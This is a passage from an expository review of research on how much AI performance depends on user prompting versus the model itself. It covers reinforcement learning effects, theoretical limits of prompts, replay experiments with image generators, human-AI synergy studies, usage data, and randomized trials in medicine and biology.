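| Model B before training: 10% on six, 0% on four | 6% | 39% | 60% |
| Model B after training: 90% on six, 20% on four | 62% | 96% | over 99% |

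Training made both models far more useful to someone who asks once. But model A only improved on problems it could already solve sometimes, and it stopped solving four of those altogether. Model B began solving four problems it had never solved before. The two trained models therefore perform rather similarly with one attempt per problem but very differently with a hundred.

A high pass@k can also come from guessing. Random guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions gives a pass@10 of 94%. Even when guessing is harder, the model may reach the right number through bad reasoning, so someone has to check the working before counting the answer as evidence of ability.

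The way reinforcement learning works favours the second explanation, at least for the simplest version. The algorithm adjusts the weights in proportion to

Σ_t ∇ log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) × R(y)

Here x is the problem, y_t is token t of the model's answer, π is the probability the model gave to that token, and R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every answer to a problem is wrong, every term is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. As a result, reinforcement learning worked badly in the password experiments when the model rarely produced a good answer to begin with.

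Morris and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. With 13 trainable parameters, their model reached 91% on GSM8K through reinforcement learning but only 83% through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given solutions. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning needs more parameters because it has to fit the many bits of information in a solution's particular wording, whereas a right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit. They also cite a 2025 comparison by Rajani and colleagues, which concluded that reinforcement learning amplifies existing capabilities.

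However, training so few parameters doesn't always recover most of the gain. With Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a version of the model specialised in mathematics, training 196 parameters recovered only 29% of the average improvement from full training, and training 100,352 recovered 80%. This weakens the case that a change of style explains the whole improvement, though it doesn't prove that full training added new reasoning.

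A model can also gain an ability when training makes its existing ones more reliable. If a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem 60% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* defines a capability as requiring a success rate above zero by a definite margin, so the model could count as having gained one. Someone who judged the model by pass@10,000 would say it had the capability all along. They can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the training added anything. Either way, the training helps a user who has a ten-step problem and no way to check thousands of answers.

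### What a prompt can't change

Users of a chat product can't retrain the model, so for them the limits of prompting matter more than the effects of training. Some of these limits follow from *attention*, the part of a transformer that lets each token take in information from earlier ones. It scores each earlier token, and softmax turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 100%.

Suppose that at some point in a question, the first layer gives 60% of its attention to "bank", 30% to "river" and 10% to "the". Now a user puts an instruction in front of the question. If the model encodes positions relative to each other, as many do, the scores of the question's own words stay the same. Let α be the share of attention that goes to the added instruction. Then

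new output = (1 − α) × old output + α × (weighted average over the instruction)

If α is one half, "bank" now gets 30%, "river" 15% and "the" 5%. The instruction takes attention away from the question and adds information of its own, but "bank" still gets twice as much attention as "river". No instruction can reverse that, but fine-tuning can, because the scores depend on the weights.

This restriction applies only to the first layer. Later layers work on output that the instruction has already altered, so the instruction can change the relative scores there. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) prove that, for a given single layer, there are datasets that no prompt of any length can make it reproduce, even a "soft" prompt, which consists of freely adjustable numbers instead of words. They also prove that there is a sufficiently strong multi-layer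 transformer that can approximate any function in a very broad class, given the right prompt.

Qiu and colleagues proved that a specially built transformer can compute any computable function if given a suitable prompt. The proof concerns only that transformer, so it doesn't contradict the limits on other models.

A model's training also limits what prompting can do. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a prompt as evidence about which of its training situations the model is in. Suppose a model has learned to predict coin tosses from only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that does so 80% of the time. If it initially gives the two coins equal probability and the prompt shows three heads in a row, it predicts heads on the next toss with 79% probability. More heads will bring that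 figure closer to 80% but never past it, so no prompt can make the model predict correctly for a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. Genewein and colleagues conclude that only changing the weights can overcome some limits of this kind. These limits are much harder to locate for a commercial model, because its training covers an enormous range of situations.

Ordinary text prompts also have a limited capacity. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that for some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers using prompts of restricted length. For example, with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 2^1,487 prompts of 100 tokens. But 2,000 yes-or-no questions have 2^2,000 possible sets of answers, so nearly all of those sets have no 100-token prompt that produces them. This limit matters for arbitrary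 facts, like the labels in the alphabet example, and much less for answers that follow from a rule the model knows. A longer prompt could list all the answers, but then the user would be supplying them.

Making a prompt longer also has drawbacks. Yu and colleagues show that a prompt much longer than the task will probably make the transformer give the same answer to every question of the same length that ends in the same token. This resembles the case in the attention formula where α is close to 1 and the question has little effect. A very short prompt, however, has little influence on the later parts of a long output.

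Yu and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a good prompt exists is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that always solves the problem quickly. Their proof relies on specially constructed transformers, so it doesn't mean that searches on real models are hopeless. But when a search fails, there is no known quick and general way to confirm that no good prompt exists.

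## Experiments that separate the user's share from the model's

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher or a program wrote the prompts. When ordinary people write them, a good result may come from the model, from what the person typed, or from what the person could have done without help. To tell these apart, an experiment has to change one and hold the others fixed.

### Running old prompts on a new model

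In *replay analysis*, researchers save the prompts people wrote for one model and run them on another. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* to measure how much of the benefit of a better model comes from the model itself and how much from people changing their prompts.

In December 2023, researchers recruited people online and gave each of them a picture to reproduce with an image generator. Like a language model, an image generator turns a text prompt into a result. The researchers randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, and participants didn't know which they had. They had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. Everyone who finished earned $4, and the best fifth earned another $8. The generators kept no memory of earlier attempts, so each prompt had to work by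 itself. The analysis covers 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts.

Jahani and colleagues scored each prompt using ten pictures generated from it, because the same prompt gives a different picture each time. A neural network called CLIP turned each picture into a list of numbers, and the score was the average cosine similarity between these lists and the list for the target. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

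Let Q(model, prompts) be the average score of a set of prompts on a model. Then

model effect = Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)

prompting effect = Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)

DALL-E 2 users wrote the "old prompts", and DALL-E 3 users wrote the "new prompts". The two effects add up to the whole gain from the upgrade because the middle term cancels. Since people were assigned to the groups at random, the groups were alike on average, and any systematic difference between their prompts came from the model they had been using.

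The table shows how much each combination gained over DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts.

| Who wrote the prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 (not significant) | +0.0164 |

The upgrade raised similarity by 0.0164. Running the old prompts on the new model accounted for 0.0084 (51%) of that gain, and changing the prompts accounted for 0.0079 (48%). The parts add up to 0.0163 rather than 0.0164 because the researchers estimated each figure separately.

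DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts 24% longer than DALL-E 2 users did. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups, so the extra length was probably description rather than padding. The longer prompts gave no significant gain on DALL-E 2.

The even split depends on the order of the calculation. If we change the prompts first and the model second, the new prompts add 0.0020 on DALL-E 2 and the new model adds the remaining 0.0144, so the prompts' share falls from about half to 12%. Both orders are valid. Most of the half credited to prompting appears only when the better prompts are used with the better model, so it isn't due to either one alone.

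In a third group, GPT-4 silently rewrote users' prompts before DALL-E 3 received them, usually adding detail. OpenAI normally leaves this feature on, but the researchers had suppressed most of the rewriting in the main comparison. The rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of using DALL-E 3, leaving a gain of 0.0069. GPT-4 hadn't seen the target picture, so any details it added were guesses.

### Half of what?

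Changes in prompting accounted for about half of the gain from the upgrade, but the experiment doesn't show that half of performance comes from prompting. The total gain was 0.19 standard deviations, which would move a typical prompt from the 50th percentile to about the 58th if the scores follow a normal curve. The changed prompts account for about 0.09 standard deviations, or about four of those eight percentile points.

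The experiment compared groups of similar people rather than skilled users with unskilled ones, so it did not find a user effect in the sense used here. If anything, it counts against the idea that prompting is a rare talent. The participants came from the general public, had no training, and found the better prompts by trial and error in a single session. Jahani and colleagues found no significant evidence that the prompting effect was larger at the top of the score range than at the bottom.

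Only the user could see the target picture, so a longer description also gave the model information it lacked. Much of the prompting effect therefore comes from information the user supplies, like the shop owner's rules about duplicate customers, rather than from drawing out the model's ability.

The journal version of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* adds a second experiment that supports this reading. In the summer of 2025, 1,857 people designed logos with the same generators. Each had a written brief, for instance for a family-owned brewery in Vermont whose logo had to include a pine tree, hops and barley. There was no target to match, so the researchers had a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compare pairs of logos, nearly 21 million pairs in all. They turned the verdicts into a strength β for each logo with the Bradley–Terry model:

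P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B)))

DALL-E 3 raised β by 0.81, which means a typical DALL-E 3 logo would beat a typical DALL-E 2 logo about 69% of the time. The new model accounted for 92.7% of the gain and the changed prompts for 7.2%, which wasn't significantly different from zero. With the model held fixed, a logo from a DALL-E 3 user's prompt would beat one from a DALL-E 2 user's prompt about 51% of the time. The DALL-E 3 users had again written prompts about a quarter longer, but the extra words barely improved their logos. Automatic prompt rewriting did no significant harm this time.

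Jahani and colleagues attribute the contrast to one task having a fixed goal and the other being open-ended. A simpler explanation fits equally well. The brief was already in words, so anyone could copy it into the prompt, whereas a picture has to be described. The logo scores are also less reliable. When the researchers asked people to judge about 19,000 pairs, the judges often disagreed too much for their verdicts to serve as a check on the model's.

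Both experiments cover one upgrade of one kind of generator, with no conversation between user and model. The user's and model's shares could be quite different for a language model that can respond with clarifying questions.

### Working alone and working with a model

Replay compares groups, so researchers have to measure each person with and without a model to find out whether some individuals get more from it than others. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) does this with data from 667 people who answered questions in subjects such as mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They worked on some questions alone and on others with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

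Comparing raw scores would be misleading, because a person who happened to get easy questions would look able. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people together. In its simplest form,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Riedl and Weidmann gave each person two ability scores, one for working alone (θ) and one for working with a model (κ). A person whose score equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The example below shows two invented people on an easy question (difficulty −1) and a hard one (difficulty 1).

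| Person | Easy, alone | Easy, with the model | Hard, alone | Hard, with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines (θ = 0, κ = 2) | 73% | 95% | 27% | 73% |
| Paul (θ = 1, κ = 1.5) | 88% | 92% | 50% | 62% |

Suppose Paul outperforms Ines when they work alone, but she outperforms him when they both use the model. If ability with the model (κ) were ability alone (θ) plus the same fixed bonus for everyone, this reversal could not happen, and a single ability would be enough to describe each person. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that, for real participants, a statistical model with two separate abilities predicted answers better than one with a single ability. The difference was 50.9 on a standard measure of predictive accuracy, with a standard error of 10.2. At about five standard errors, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

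According to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, people working alone got 56% of the questions right, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. Riedl and Weidmann report on their project page that people improved by 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. The gap between the models shrank from 32 points to 6 when people used them. *ChatBench*, a collection of 7,336 conversations about 396 exam questions, also found that a model's accuracy when answering alone didn't predict the accuracy of people using it.

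Adding the gains to the 56% gives about 85% with GPT-4o and 79% with Llama. The Llama figure is surprisingly high. If a person and Llama made their mistakes independently, and the person always recognised the right answer when either of them had it, they would still miss the questions that both got wrong, which is 0.44 × 0.61, or 27%, and would score 73%. Perhaps the conversations produced answers that neither had at the start. But the gains are estimates adjusted for difficulty and ability, so adding them to a raw score is rough. According to Northeastern, the people also worked alone before they worked with the model, so they may have warmed up.

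People with lower solo ability gained the most, although those with higher ability still did best overall. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* reports that the people who gained most on questions the model can solve also tended to gain most on questions it can't, with a correlation of 0.80 (interval 0.53 to 0.96). "Collaborative ability" is therefore more than a willingness to copy the model's answer, because copying alone should help only on questions the model can solve.

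### Perspective-taking

Riedl and Weidmann also looked for what makes someone good at working with a model, and found a link with *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes or wants. People with more of this ability did better with a model but no better alone. Riedl told a Northeastern University reporter, "There's no special AI skill," and the university presented the result as a finding about empathy.

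In Northeastern's examples, some participants opened the chat with "Help me answer this question" and didn't include the question. Others told the model that they were bad at mathematics and wanted an explanation fit for a twelve-year-old. Someone who thinks about what the model can and can't see will paste in the question. This skill is part of theory of mind, which doesn't include warmth towards the model. Some people plainly lack the skill, but it works by changing the text the model receives. Riedl likewise says that the ability shows up in how people write their prompts, and that the model then writes a better answer.

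The experiment didn't assign participants their theory of mind, so theory of mind may be a proxy for something else. General intelligence is an unlikely explanation because it should also have helped people working alone. But practice with chatbots or a habit of writing in full sentences would help only people working with a model, as theory of mind seemed to. Riedl and Weidmann partly address this by looking at changes within the same person. The model's replies were better at moments when the user showed more perspective-taking, which a lasting trait can't explain. A temporary difference might explain it, since someone who partly understands a question can explain it better to the model and is also more likely to answer it correctly.

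*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* goes further, stating that access to AI gives no benefit when theory of mind is zero. Its estimate is −0.07, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70. If these are log-odds, the usual unit in such models, someone who would answer half the questions correctly alone might answer anywhere from 30% to 67% correctly with AI. That interval is too wide to show that there is no benefit. The estimate may also be an extrapolation, since few people are likely to have no theory of mind at all.

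Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that the standard methods of item response theory were designed for human test data, which AI benchmark data often don't resemble. That concern is smaller here because Riedl and Weidmann were rating people. But each participant answered only a few questions in each condition, too few to certify any one of them as good with AI, though enough to find a pattern across all 667.

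### Do people get better with practice?

If using a model well is a skill, people should improve with experience. Anthropic (2026) looked for this in the March edition of its Economic Index, which analyses how people use Claude. It sampled conversations from one week in February and compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else.

| What the comparison holds fixed | Lead of longer-standing users |
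|---|---|
| Nothing | about 5 percentage points |
| The task | about 3 points |
| The task, the Claude model, the kind of use and the country | about 4 points |

These figures are differences in the share of conversations that succeeded, whereas the "10% higher" success rate in the report's summary is a relative figure. Holding the task fixed means comparing, for example, longer-standing and new users who both asked for a company valuation. This matters because longer-standing users bring different tasks. They used Claude for work more often, by 7 percentage points, and wrote prompts that took more schooling to understand.

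Claude judged each conversation's success from the transcript alone, so it couldn't tell whether the valuation was right or whether anyone used it. An experienced user who states the goal clearly and says when it has been met may get a better mark for the same work.

A more serious problem is that people were not randomly assigned to be old or new users. Suppose half of the people who sign up succeed in 75% of their conversations, the other half succeed in 65%, and no one improves. If the less successful half quit within six months, the remaining old users succeed 75% of the time and new users succeed 70% of the time, a gap of 5 points without any learning. Early adopters may also have been more technical from the start. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and says it will be better able to separate them from learning over time. The cleanest way would be to follow the same people from their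 first week.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines users' knowledge of the task instead of their experience with the product. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated how expert each user seemed at the task. An accountant who has never written Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce would count as an expert at that task. A session counted as a "verified success" if Claude judged it successful and found firm evidence, such as a passing test or an explicit confirmation from the user.

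| Measure | Users rated novice | Users rated intermediate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Gave up with no code written, among sessions that ran into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare sessions of the same kind, value, subject and month. Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working grasp of the subject helped nearly as much as mastery. Training as a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

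This agrees well with the experiments on instruction files and expert procedures, where knowledge of the work was what helped. However, the ratings are partly circular. To judge expertise, Claude looked at whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that was going badly could make its user look like a novice. It also looked at what the user asked to have checked, and a user who asks for tests leaves behind the evidence that counts as verification. Some of the gap between 15% and 30% may therefore come from how Anthropic defined the two measures.

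### Difficult prompts and difficult replies

The January 2026 edition of the Economic Index reports a correlation that looks like much stronger evidence for the importance of the user. Claude estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each prompt and each reply, and Anthropic (2026) averaged these estimates by country and by US state. The correlation between the prompt and reply averages was 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across the 50 states, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Anthropic concluded that how people prompt Claude determines how effective it can be.

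The correlation doesn't support that, because neither number measures whether the reply was good. A good reply to "Why is the sky blue?" might take eight years of schooling to read, and a good reply to "What accounts for the wavelength dependence of scattering in the atmosphere?" might take sixteen. Both can be correct, and a wrong reply to the second question would take just as much schooling to read as a correct one. The correlation shows that Claude answers in roughly the same register as the question, and a person who wants the harder version can ask for it.

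Subject matter alone would produce much of the correlation. If people in one country mostly ask about software and people in another mostly ask about recipes, both the prompts and the replies will be harder to read in the first country, regardless of the users' skill. Country averages also hide the differences between individuals, and the claim is about those differences.

The same report also includes Claude's judgment of whether each task succeeded, which is closer to a measure of quality and doesn't follow the prompts' reading level in the same way. Across countries, success was lower where prompts took more schooling to understand, possibly because people there attempted harder tasks. Across US states, success was higher where prompts took more schooling to understand, but the link was no longer statistically significant once Anthropic controlled for other factors. Across tasks on Claude.ai,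 success fell slightly, from 70% for tasks needing less than a high-school education to 66% for college-level tasks.

In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what they produced, such as recipes, apps or academic papers. The years of schooling needed for prompts and replies were again correlated (0.87), but replies needed about one more year than prompts, and 2.6 more for images and graphics. A simply worded request can evidently get a more sophisticated result. Anthropic adds that part of the difference may be only one of style, since people type tersely and Claude answers in polished prose.

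Another comparison in the January report may be better evidence of what users contribute. Success fell as tasks got longer, but it fell much more slowly on Claude.ai, where people converse with the model, than in requests from developers' software, where Anthropic could see only one prompt and one reply. The success rate dropped to 50% in the software requests for tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours, while the trend line for Claude.ai reaches 50% at about 19 hours. Anthropic suggests that users break long tasks into steps and correct mistakes along the way. That is plausible, but the 19-hour figure is an extrapolation, the two groups bring different tasks, and people probably avoid giving Claude work they expect it to fail at.

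### Trials of teaching people to prompt

The most direct test of whether prompting skill matters is to teach it to some people and not to others. Many randomised trials of AI at work instead test the effect of access to AI. The most famous, "Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier" (working paper, September 2023; *Organization Science*, March 2026), mainly compared management consultants who had AI with consultants who didn't. Those with AI did better on some tasks and worse on others that looked equally hard. Harvard Business School revisits the study in *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional materials, and examined how the effect varied between users. If some people gain more from access than others, prompting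 skill is one possible reason, but so are prior knowledge and effort.

*Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025) comes closer to separating the user's share from the model's. Around a hundred people had three sessions with a chatbot, trained on one of three sets of prompting guidelines, and then had three more sessions. Both the prompts and the conversations as a whole improved after training (p = 0.005 and p = 0.002). Which set of guidelines people learned made no detectable difference (p = 0.82 and p = 0.88).

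Perhaps any sensible advice works about equally well. Or perhaps people improved because they had already done three sessions, and would have improved without any advice, as the participants in Jahani and colleagues' experiment did. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison group that had the same practice but no guidelines. With about 35 people for each set of guidelines, the study could also easily have missed a modest difference between the sets.

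*Prompt Coach* (2026) tested an automated tutor on professional software developers. Before the lessons, their prompts averaged 63 out of 100. They scored well on clarity (80) but poorly on stating constraints (51) and on saying how the program should handle errors (53). Their scores rose after the lessons, and every participant agreed that the tutor had improved their prompts. However, a language model scored the prompts using the same instructions as the tutor's own evaluator, so the lessons taught developers to meet the criteria they were scored on. The scores also rate the prompts and not the resulting code. A more complete prompt may sometimes produce the same program as a less complete one, since models in Yang and colleagues' experiments met many requirements that nobody had stated.

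Comparing guided and unguided users of the same model avoids some of these problems. *From Offloading to Engagement* (2025) made this comparison with 150 people in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also included people working alone and a model working alone, and assessed the critical reasoning in 450 responses. But guidance can still improve the final response in two ways. A structured prompt may get a better reply from the model, or writing the prompt may make the person think harder without improving the model's reply. Scoring the model's replies separately from the person's final response would help show which had happened.

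Experiments may also understate what people can achieve with AI, because most of them aren't designed to help participants learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reached this conclusion by re-examining studies in which people made decisions with advice from an AI. An earlier analysis of this literature found that, on average, people and AI together did not beat the better of the two working alone. The re-analysis found tentatively better results when people were told afterwards whether their decisions were right. Explanations from the AI went with better results when people also had this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. If that holds up, people need to learn when to trust the AI's answer, which advice about wording prompts won't teach them.

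The size of these trials is a problem too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, a trial that compares two separate groups needs about

n ≈ 16 / d²

people in each. If training had an effect as large as the change in prompts had in the image experiment, about 0.09 standard deviations, the trial would need nearly 2,000 people in each group. An effect of 0.2 would need 400. With 50 in each group, only an effect of more than half a standard deviation would be likely to show up.

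## Models that score well alone and poorly with a user

In several trials, a model solved nearly every problem when researchers pasted in the full details, but people who used it did much worse. Poor prompting may not explain the whole shortfall, because someone can describe a problem well and still end up with the wrong answer if the model misreads the description or the person doesn't act on a correct reply.

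### Ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the largest of these trials. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose a healthcare service on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

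Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right service. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and their combined lists became the answer key. Each scenario also included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, often the National Health Service's. Each participant completed at most two scenarios, and each group provided 600 responses.

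On their own, with the full scenario and the same questions, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right service 56.3% of the time. People using those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right service about as often as the people using models, but was significantly better at naming relevant conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. At that ratio, if a third of the people using models named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group did.

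The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the answer key, with no penalty for wrong ones, so longer lists were more likely to be marked correct. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. For the choice of service, which had a single right answer, the gap was about 12 points instead of 60.

### Asking, answering and adopting

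A user working with a model can end up without the right answer for three reasons. The user may leave out relevant facts, which is the only one of the three that is a failure of prompting. The model may draw the wrong conclusion from the facts it is given, or the user may not accept a correct conclusion.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether the model had mentioned a relevant condition at any point in the conversation. Let A be the success rate of the model alone, C the share of conversations that mention a relevant condition, and F the share of users' final answers that include one. Then

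A − F = (A − C) + (C − F)

The first bracket is the loss from asking and answering together, and the second is roughly the loss from adopting.

| Model | Full scenario, no user (A) | Mentioned in conversation (C) | User's final answer (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 points of the loss came from asking and answering, and at least 34 came from users not adopting the model's suggestions. More than half of the loss therefore came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The split is approximate because some users may have known the condition without the model's help. If so, users ignored more correct suggestions than these figures imply.

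Users' failure to adopt the right suggestion is partly understandable. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so users did little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. Fuller descriptions of the symptoms might have helped here too, by leading the models to suggest fewer wrong conditions.

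To find out what went wrong earlier, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. Some users asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's reply could be. One user withheld symptoms on purpose, to check the model's suggestions against them afterwards. People who are better at the perspective-taking that Riedl and Weidmann measured might leave out less.

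The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model gave too much weight to an incidental mention of Saudi Arabia. In two others, the model first answered correctly, then added wrong answers when the user supplied more detail. In the most alarming case, two people described a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither user could have known which wording would work, so it would be unfair to call the second user bad at prompting.

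Thirty conversations are too few to show how much of the 26-point loss came from users' descriptions and how much from the model's answers. Even if all of it came from the descriptions, perfect ones would have recovered less than half of the total loss, unless they also made the right suggestion easier to recognise.

### Doctors using models

The same gap appeared in a late 2023 trial with doctors, who should be better than the public at knowing which symptoms to mention and judging a suggested diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half the doctors used GPT-4 and half did not. Graders scored both the diagnosis and the reasoning, including the evidence for and against each possibility. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for doctors without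 it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

Poor prompting is a plausible explanation, because the researchers refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone over several attempts, while the doctors wrote their own. The doctors may also have stuck with their first ideas or dismissed good advice. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) kept the cases and the scoring scheme but changed the interface. It used a version of GPT-4 customised to make its own diagnosis, compare it with the doctor's, and set out where the two agreed and disagreed. The 70 doctors pasted in the whole case, which left little room for prompting mistakes. Those who consulted the model first scored 85%, and those who consulted it after giving their own answers scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw its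 reply. The model alone scored 90% according to the abstract and 87% according to the results section, and neither group of doctors scored significantly lower.

The gap had nearly closed without anyone learning to write better prompts. However, the 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who later consulted the model, not from a separate control group, so some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again. The transcripts also suggested that the answers doctors pasted in influenced the model's diagnosis, which was supposed to be independent. A user can therefore weaken a second opinion by including the first one in the prompt.

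A trial in Pakistan tested doctors who had already learned to use language models. According to its registry entry, Veeva's *the impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among medical doctors*, participants needed at least ten hours of instruction, with hands-on practice in writing prompts and checking the output. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that, among the 58 who finished, those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. The gain was much larger than in the American trial, but it doesn't show that the training worked, because both groups had received it. The control group's low score also left much more room for improvement. GPT-4o alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors using it.

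The clearest evidence about whether users adopt a model's suggestions comes from a trial in which the participants wrote no prompts. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, recruited 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists in France. One group gave a first answer to each case, saw suggestions that GPT-5 had produced in advance, and could then revise their answer. A case counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

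| Doctors and model | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| American doctors, GPT-4 used as they liked | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| American doctors, case pasted into customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Trained doctors in Pakistan, GPT-4o | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Mostly kidney specialists, shown GPT-5's suggestions | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The 20-point gap in the last row can't be due to the doctors' prompting. In 178 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but the doctors corrected only 85 of these answers. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion. These doctors would have scored higher if they had trusted GPT-5 more.

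Trusting the model more doesn't always help, because the model may be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained doctors ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, and a score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation, calculated from three other models' ratings. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The extra information helped them decide which recommendations to doubt, which is a different skill from writing a good prompt.

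### Novices on biology tasks

Two studies from 2026 tested people with little biology training, and their headline results seem to conflict.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a series of tasks in a physical laboratory. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use the leading models of mid-2025 as well. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

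So few people finished that the result can't show models were useless. Two more successes in the group with models would have reversed the order. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and experts and forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

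The computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave 57 novices written and programming problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high.

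The models often did even better without the novices. On a molecular biology test, for example, the models scored 49.2% alone, while novices using them scored 25.3%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model especially helps on open-ended problems. But the novices' lead may have little to do with collaboration. A few participants had found questions from this exam posted in full online, and the novices could consult several models and the web, while each model working alone got a single prompt.

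The laboratory study required more of novices after the model replied than the written test did. On the test, a novice only had to recognise a correct reply and copy it down. In the laboratory, novices had to carry out the instructions by hand, notice when something had gone wrong and try again, often over several days. The main laboratory measure also gave no credit for partial success. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual technique is easier to learn by watching.

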